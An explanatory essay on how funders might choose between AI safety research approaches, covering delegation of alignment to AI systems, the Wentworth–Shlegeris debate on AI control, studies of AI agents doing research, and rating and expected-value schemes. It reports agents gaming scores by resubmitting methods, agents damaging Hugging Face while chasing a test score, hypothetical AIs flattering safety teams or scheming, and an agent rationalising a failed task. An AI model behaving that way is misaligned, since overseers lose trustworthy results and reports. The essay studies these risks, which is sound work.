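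Money saved for later can also be lost before it is spent. Cook and Corlouer based the starting money in their model on about $32 billion held by donors to effective altruism. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. In their model, halving the starting money reduces the measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

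## Can the hardest problems be left to later AI systems?

Funders might also postpone the hardest safety research because they expect AI systems to do it. On this view, people only have to make the next generation of AI trustworthy and useful enough to work out how to make superintelligence safe. That work may be very difficult and have to happen quickly, and human researchers are few and slow compared with thousands of copies of an AI system.

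By this argument, work on near-term systems can have long-term value even if its methods fail on superintelligence, as long as they work on the systems that will study it. Reading a model's written reasoning, for example, might stop working in a few years but remain useful long enough for people to supervise the AI that finds a replacement.

### How people would hand over the research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describe the plan step by step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A company builds AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and checks that they aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People and agents then study the next generation together and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If that probability is low enough, the company puts the new generation to work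 on the one after it. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents are better than humans at all of it.

The company can't use this procedure for the first generation of agents, so human researchers have to establish by themselves that those agents aren't scheming. Every later handover has to succeed too, so the overall chance of failure grows with each one, as it does in nested oversight.

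People can hand work over to AI gradually. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that people will fully trust AI with some tasks well before they trust it with all of them. But partial trust may save less work than it seems. According to *Automation collapse*, if people check AI-written alignment methods by testing them, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for human-written methods.

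*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms, because people must still build the AI that does the rest, and getting that right is the last piece of alignment work. Supporters of delegation can accept this, because they are betting that this last piece is much easier than aligning superintelligence directly.

### Research that looks right and isn't

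In January 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against relying on later AI systems to solve the hardest problems. He distinguished an early stage, with transformative AI of roughly human ability, from a later stage with superintelligence. He considered 2 to 20 per cent a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems would scheme successfully, but he thought most of the danger came from the later stage. In his view, early systems might be harmless and still fail to solve the problem people gave them.

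Wentworth expected early systems to produce "slop", research that looks fine and is wrong. He compared it to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with tiny fanned tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell. Alignment researchers have the same problem, because they can't observe a real superintelligence before they need the answer.

In one of his scenarios, the AI flatters the safety team by finding clever arguments for its favourite ideas. In another, the team asks the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal and gets subtly mistaken reassurances. In a third, somebody correctly establishes that the AI isn't scheming and concludes that its research must be sound. The company's leaders could also ignore the safety team, or implement a cruder version of its solution that doesn't work.

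The same AI might make real breakthroughs in mathematics and programming, where people can check the results. Training rewards answers that human judges approve of. This produces good work when their judgement is reliable, but if it has predictable weaknesses, the AI learns to exploit them. A company could therefore come to trust its AI because of successes that are little evidence of how good the AI's alignment research is.

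Bowkis and colleagues develop a similar worry in more detail. They think people will find AI's errors harder to spot than human errors, partly because training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that people never make, or give arguments that no human can follow. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear evidence of an error could be a misaligned superintelligence.

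Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a company starts with a 50 per cent estimate that its next model is scheming, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless, the probability falls only to about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but copies of one model share their training and could easily share a mistaken theory.

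### Shlegeris's reply

Wentworth was criticizing AI control, the work on safely getting useful results from systems that people can't fully trust. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is one of the main proponents of control, called the objection a reasonable account of the field's limitations, but he didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20 per cent of all safety research effort.

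His main reason was that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is good whatever happens later. He added that control was never meant to be a complete plan, and that bad research would be much harder to deal with if the AI were also working against people. Wentworth expected scheming at that stage to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems. About eight months later, he wrote that they had found their point of disagreement but hadn't argued it out.

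Later events partly support Shlegeris. OpenAI's agents did serious damage in the attack on Hugging Face, so restraining early systems is plainly useful. But the agents seem to have been trying to get a better test score, which isn't the long-term scheming the two men disagreed about. Calling the work "robustly good" also only means that it has some value, and a funder needs to know how valuable it is compared with work on the later stage.

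### A model with two stages

One reader put numbers on Wentworth's argument. If *r*₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the early stage and *r*₂ the risk in the later one, then

chance of survival = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)

The reader set the risk at 10 per cent for the early stage and 99 per cent for the later one, which gives a 0.9 per cent chance of surviving both. The reader then assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on. Spending it on the early stage would cut that risk to 5 per cent and raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending it on the later stage would cut that risk to 98 per cent and raise the overall chance to 1.8 per cent.

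The small-looking change from 99 to 98 per cent does far more because it nearly doubles the chance of getting through the later stage. In general, a chance of survival *s* corresponds to odds of *s* / (1 − *s*). Doubling those odds gives a new chance of 2*s* / (1 + *s*), so

total chance of survival is multiplied by 2 / (1 + *s*)

This factor is close to 2 for a stage that people will almost certainly not survive and close to 1 for a stage that is already safe. Doubling the odds therefore always helps more at the riskier stage, whether that stage comes early or late. The table adds an opposite case, in which the early stage is the riskier one.

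| Early risk, later risk | No extra work | Early odds doubled | Later odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 99% | 0.009 | 0.0095 | 0.018 |
| 50%, 10% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.474 |

The reader presented the model as an answer to Wentworth, arguing that the future is so valuable that raising the chance of survival by even 0.0005 would be worth a billion dollars. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control is worthless, but on the same numbers the billion does 18 times as much good in the later stage, so Wentworth is still right about which stage should come first.

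That ranking depends heavily on the assumption that a doubling costs the same in both stages. It may cost more in the later stage, because researchers can experiment on early systems now but have no superintelligence to study. If a billion dollars spent directly on the later stage achieved less than about an eighteenth of what the model assumes, the early stage would be the better place to spend it, even with Wentworth's pessimism.

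The model also treats the stages as separate, although the case for delegation is that the early stage affects the later one. We can add this by writing

chance of surviving the later stage = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

where *q* is the chance that early systems produce sound research that people recognise and use, *a* is the chance of surviving the later stage if they do, and *b* is the chance if they don't. Suppose *q* is 0.1, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01. With an early risk of 10 per cent, the total chance of survival is 0.053. Halving the early risk raises it to 0.056, while raising *q* to 0.2 raises it to 0.097.

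Work on near-term systems can therefore reduce the later risk if it makes those systems' research more reliable. Control could also do this, by preventing sabotage. Wentworth and Shlegeris in effect disagree about what keeps *q* low. Control helps in both stages if the cause is mostly deliberate sabotage, but it does not reduce the larger problem if the cause is mostly unintentional error.

### What AI researchers can do so far

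Two studies from August 2026 gave research tasks to the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, with very different results.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether teams of five AI agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

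Three to five tests measured each kind of misbehaviour. On each test, the researchers calculated what fraction *c* of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Using the geometric mean discourages an agent from doing well on some tests and neglecting others. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

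The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also helped on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' method closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the best human idea, according to Anthropic.

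The contest wasn't very fair. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result mainly as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

Their experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest to real delegation. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, acted as the AI researcher and improved the stronger model's behaviour with only about 2,400 training examples. But the stronger model had already had some alignment training, and the researchers scored the result with the same auditing tool that had guided the work.

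Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts, and none became a reported method. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. They gave agents six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

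The agents did all the engineering without help, and the graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One failed to build the detector it was asked for and then argued that no such detector could exist, which the grader called a "'proof by example' fallacy".

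Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Several of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, the verdicts weren't close, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed much the same weaknesses when the researchers repeated one of the tasks with it.

The contrast fits Bowkis and colleagues' distinction between tasks with clear criteria and tasks that need judgement. It supports Wentworth less directly, because he fears errors that experts miss. Experts recognised that these agents' research was bad, and the agents tended to withdraw exciting claims rather than invent evidence for them. However, the graders had spent months on the same questions, and nobody will have that advantage when judging the work of an AI that studies superintelligence.

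### Starting with what people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests getting around the problem by first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, doing a huge amount of it, and using the results to safely automate the more conceptual research. He thinks this has a real chance of working. The Anthropic study is decent evidence for the first half of his plan. There is much less evidence for the second half, because people may not learn how to judge an argument about superintelligence even from thousands of improved test scores.

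Delegating this work to AI could also bring the danger sooner, because anything that makes AI a better researcher can help a company build superintelligence as well as make it safe. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, and that making AI both safer and more useful was still a good bet. Another reader, commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argued that research on AI's abilities may be inherently easier to automate, because people can judge its success by revenue and other objective measures, and can recover from a failure and try again.

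Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. Developers also struggle to measure whether a model can do week-long tasks, so safety and capabilities research may both slow down. Early AI systems that do research could also help without solving alignment, by producing evidence of danger clear enough to persuade companies or governments to wait.

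### Unfinished theory as a guide for AI

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a long theoretical project is still valuable if transformative AI arrives before humans finish it, because AI systems could finish it. Human work determines which lines of research are clear enough to hand over. If nobody develops agent foundations now, people will later have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, even theory that humans would need decades to make practical is worth advancing in the last few years or months before transformative AI.

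A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that an early arrival would still cut the usefulness of such work by about a factor of ten. He argued that theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and that a wrong theory could mislead the AI. He also suspected that theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

The earlier example of short and long projects shows how much Nesov's factor of ten matters. In that example, an early arrival made the long project worthless, so the short project with some carry-over was the better choice if early arrival was more than 41 per cent likely. If the long project's unfinished theory instead keeps a tenth of its value, the threshold rises only to 44 per cent, and if it keeps half, to 64 per cent. Nesov's argument therefore changes a funder's decision only if AI can make quite good use of unfinished work.

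The evidence on that is mixed. Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from, and those teams did no better than teams that chose their own direction. But both groups had read the published research, and it influenced their work. On flattery, 98 per cent of the methods trained a model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that built on a 2023 paper. In one trial without the literature review, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29. Existing human work seems to influence AI researchers, which supports Nesov, but it could influence them just as strongly in a bad direction.

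Readers discussing *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* also asked who would let AI pursue the theory. Companies control most of the computing power, and their leaders may not care about agent foundations. One reader answered that outsiders could use the public models, which would be nearly as good. That has become less certain. Anthropic deliberately limited its strongest model's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use it for their study.

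If Nesov is right, theorists should also put more effort into stating their questions clearly and explaining how to recognise a correct answer, since a future AI researcher and the people checking its work would need both. They could leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes them easier. They would also have to convince AI companies that the theory is worth pursuing.

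## How can the approaches be compared in one estimate?

When a funder chooses between a theorist and a chatbot team, the theorist may have a better chance of helping with far more capable systems, but the chatbot team is more likely to finish in time. Several researchers have proposed ways to combine such judgements into a rating.

### Critch's ratings

In his 2020 essay, Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much it helps existential safety, and separate scores for how much a researcher would learn from working in it and how neglected it was. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had hardly deferred to other researchers. The table shows six of the areas.

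| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar situations | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning from human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness scored 1 mainly because Critch expected it to bring release dates forward. He also thought companies would always pay for it, since they can't sell unreliable products.

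Critch's score of 3 for agent foundations is harder to interpret. Suppose people hand an AI system a million decisions. To be even 55 per cent sure that none causes a disaster, they need each one to have about a 99.99994 per cent chance of being safe. Critch therefore thought it important to understand agents extremely well. But the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system with bad goals. One reader pointed out that a single score can't distinguish an area that hardly matters from one that could do a lot of good and a lot of harm. A funder would treat the two differently, because in the second it could choose to support only the safer applications.

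Christiano would have ranked several of the areas differently. He suspected that Critch's unusual rankings came from unusual estimates of how large each risk is, and said that an argument about the risks' relative size was the main thing that would change his mind. Critch later wrote that he thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Christiano saw AI competently doing things that nobody wants as a direct route to disaster, so in his view alignment research directly reduces the danger. Critch's table has no column for the size of each risk, so someone who shares Christiano's view can't adjust the scores to fit it.

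Another reader, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, objected to the high scores for interpretability and accountability and rated both lower. Such companies already have to document every step of development and let a regulator audit the records. He argued that governments could demand the same of AI companies without new research in either area.

### A questionnaire for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers answer 15 questions about each safety paper they write. Researchers would identify which dangers the work reduces, directly or through influences such as safety culture, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent a large loss of life. They would also check for warning signs: findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions, or a method that depends on reliable people or conflicts with commercial pressure. Six of the questions are about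 whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities.

Two of the questions are especially useful to a funder. One is whether any practical system could ever do the task much better than people. If not, human-level AI might solve the problem anyway, and work done now would make little difference. Hendrycks and Mazeika think detecting planted behaviour passes this test, because people already can't inspect a neural network unaided.

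The other asks researchers to argue against their own project. In the worked examples, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that reliable detection of planted behaviour could make armed forces more willing to trust AI. They also note that a project on moral behaviour in text games had made a language model run more efficiently. For the theorem about power-seeking, they answered only "N/A".

That answer shows the weakness of asking researchers to judge work they favour. Two of the five worked examples are papers Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to write. The questionnaire also has no weights, so nobody can tell whether two warning signs outweigh one large benefit, and it has no question about when transformative AI might arrive. Untested theory counts as fragile, on the grounds that plausible ideas are abundant and untested ones usually have little value. Someone who expects the paradigm to change would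 reject that premise. Hendrycks and Mazeika do say that no single answer is decisive.

They also scored twelve problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and argued that researchers should use the product of the three scores to guide their choice of problem. Honesty and avoiding power-seeking both score 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Transparency, their name for interpretability, scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, the lowest of the twelve. Critch gave interpretability one of his two highest scores for helpfulness, and it still ranks second of his ten areas when helpfulness is multiplied by neglect in 2020. The two schemes are only two years apart, yet they would lead a funder to nearly opposite decisions about interpretability.

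In a companion essay, Hendrycks listed objections next to each rating. One objection to work on avoiding power-seeking is that no army would want a system that limits its own power. This is helpful, but the essay doesn't show how much such an objection should lower the rating.

### Averaging many opinions

A survey should depend less on one person's views. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 105 technical research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages for each area. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Research on forecasting new abilities as models grow came first with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), and tests for abilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came second with 20.22.

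Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 other areas because they had too few ratings to be ranked.

In this survey, an area counted as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this definition puts long-term research at a disadvantage. A low score for theory is therefore weak evidence against a project meant to take longer than two years.

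### Building the estimate

Recent economic models include time, but they treat safety research as a single quantity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Without protection, the final model in Gan's example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a similar stock. These economic models can help a company decide how much safety research to do, but not which approach to choose, because they assume that all safety knowledge carries over to later AI models.

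To compare approaches, we can combine the judgements from earlier sections in one formula. For each possible timeline *t*, let

- *P* be the probability of that timeline,
- *r* the chance that the work is ready in time,
- *c* the chance that it carries over, if it is ready,
- *u* the chance that nobody else would have done it in time, if it is ready and carries over, and
- *G* the gain if it works.

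Then

value = sum over timelines of (*P* × *r* × *c* × *u* × *G*) + present payoff − harm

The present payoff should include only benefits that users wouldn't have had anyway. The gain can differ between timelines because the same reduction in risk may do more good in one than in another.

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder can support either a method for current models or a theory project. Each would bring the same gain, set to 1, if it worked, and neither has any present payoff or does any harm.

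| Project | Arrival of transformative AI | *P* | *r* | *c* | *u* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method for current models | Early | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.049 |
| Method for current models | Late | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Theory project | Early | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Theory project | Late | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.147 |

The method is worth 0.063 in total and the theory project 0.155, about two and a half times as much. If transformative AI arrives early, the theory will almost certainly be too late. But a late arrival is more likely, and in that case the theory has a fair chance of being ready and few competitors. The method will be ready in either case, but if transformative AI arrives late, the method will probably no longer work, and companies would probably have developed it themselves.

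Suppose a sceptic gives the theory only a 0.15 chance of being ready for a late arrival, instead of 0.5. The theory's total falls to 0.053, and the method becomes the better choice. The order switches when that chance is about 0.18.

### Finding the number people disagree about

The totals mean little, because the inputs are invented. The exercise is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. We can change one input at a time and see when the order reverses:

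| Input | Value in the example | The method becomes better if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival | 0.3 | above 0.59 |
| Theory ready for a late arrival | 0.5 | below 0.18 |
| Theory carries over to late systems | 0.7 | below 0.26 |
| Nobody else would do the theory by a late arrival | 0.6 | below 0.22 |
| Nobody else would develop the method by an early arrival | 0.3 | above 0.87 |
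| Method carries over to early systems | 0.6 | no possible value |

Even if the method were certain to carry over to early systems, its total would be only 0.095, so disagreement about whether it will carry over doesn't affect the decision. It would be more useful to discuss how long the theory will take or when transformative AI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35 to 65 per cent for the chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028. That range includes the threshold of 0.59, so people who accept the forecast could still choose differently.

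These terms help clarify the dispute over Critch's ratings. Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's safety strategy, thought he and Critch might agree about how strongly companies are already motivated to make AI do what people want, which concerns *u*. Shah had put the risk of an existential failure of this kind at 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. If they did agree about companies' motivation, he wrote, they mainly disagreed about whether existing institutions would govern AI well enough, and he was much more optimistic than Critch. That concerns *G*. Critch expected a large gain from better governance and Shah a smaller one, so more evidence about companies' incentives wouldn't bring them closer together.

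People who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about values. Suppose the gain is 100 units instead of 1. The theory project then leads by about 9.3 units, so the funder should prefer the method if its present payoff, minus any harm, is worth more than that. To judge this, someone has to decide how many avoided falsehoods are worth a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

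### What can go wrong with the numbers

The factors may depend on one another, as they did in the calculation of carry-over. A theory that is easy to develop is more likely to be ready, but others are also more likely to finish it. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the theory is ready for a late arrival with probability 0.9, and the chance that nobody else would do it is 0.3. If it is hard, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the average of the products is 0.18, while the product of the averages is 0.30. Using 0.18 lowers the theory project's total from 0.155 to 0.097, so it stays ahead by a much smaller margin.

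Supporters of a field also tend to rate it too highly. Someone who overstates each of three factors by a fifth makes the product of the three 73 per cent too large, even though no single number looks unreasonable. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of their experts from among researchers who had written important papers in each area, and encouraged the experts to rate only areas they knew well. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether the experts favoured their own research. A funder can reduce this problem by asking a supporter and a critic to fill in the table separately.

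A project can also look worse simply because somebody has described more of the steps it depends on, since each added factor with a probability below 1 lowers the total. Both projects need the same list of factors, and the funder should be suspicious of a very low total that comes from many moderately doubtful steps.

### Spreading effort and concentrating it

Even a reliable estimate wouldn't mean that all the money should go to the project with the highest total. The first researchers on a problem usually take the best opportunities, so each further million achieves less. Suppose a project's results grow with the square root of its funding, which means that four times the money achieves twice as much. If *a* and *b* are the totals for the theory project and the method, then

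best share for theory = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

With a total of 0.155 for theory and 0.063 for the other project, theory should get about 86 per cent of the budget. With the sceptic's total of 0.053 for theory, it should get about 41 per cent. If returns didn't diminish, the same disagreement would move the whole budget from one project to the other. Spreading the money therefore also reduces the harm from an error in the estimate.

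People's skills are another reason to spread effort. A mathematician who studies ideal agents may be a mediocre engineer, and moving her to the chatbot team would lower both that team's chance of success and the theory's. One objection Hendrycks lists is that good work on moral decision-making requires some training in ethics, which few AI researchers have. Those without it might produce poor work that becomes influential.

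The best reason to support more than one approach is that they can fail for different reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still work. This works only if the layers don't share a weakness, as methods that all rely on a model's written reasoning would. In the invented example, about 95 per cent of the theory project's value comes from a late arrival and about 78 per cent of the method's from an early one, so a funder who supports both is better prepared for either.

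This doesn't justify supporting everything that other people ignore. A commenter on Critch's essay asked why anyone should put all their hopes on "plan A" while "plan B" was neglected. Christiano replied that he wasn't proposing that, and asked why plan B would be much more important even before considering neglect. Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that people give neglect too much weight because it is the easiest factor to estimate.

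Some projects achieve almost nothing until they are large. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated eight areas as highly important but hard to advance with $10 million over two years. Control of access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Most of the eight concerned security, and the rest concerned a deeper understanding of models. Giving $10 million to each of the 105 areas would cost more than a billion dollars and might still leave these eight without enough to succeed. A funder should either pay for a large enough programme in such an area or leave it to someone who can.

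Hendrycks and Mazeika also conclude from their calculation of civilisation's expected lifetime that adding nines of reliability doesn't have steeply diminishing returns. The returns do diminish steeply when measured by the amount of risk removed. Going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability removes 9 percentage points of risk, while going from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes only 0.9. The case for concentrating on reliability is therefore stronger for someone who cares mainly about the very distant future than for someone who wants civilisation to survive the next few decades.

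How to use the estimate also depends on the funder's size. A single researcher or small foundation hardly changes how crowded a field is, so either can usually put everything into its best option and rely on others to cover the rest. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider ratings of importance, neglectedness and tractability suitable for individual researchers but not for whole research communities or grantmakers. If everyone followed the same ratings and left the crowded problems, those problems would soon become neglected. A large funder has to repeat the estimate as its own grants change how crowded each field is.
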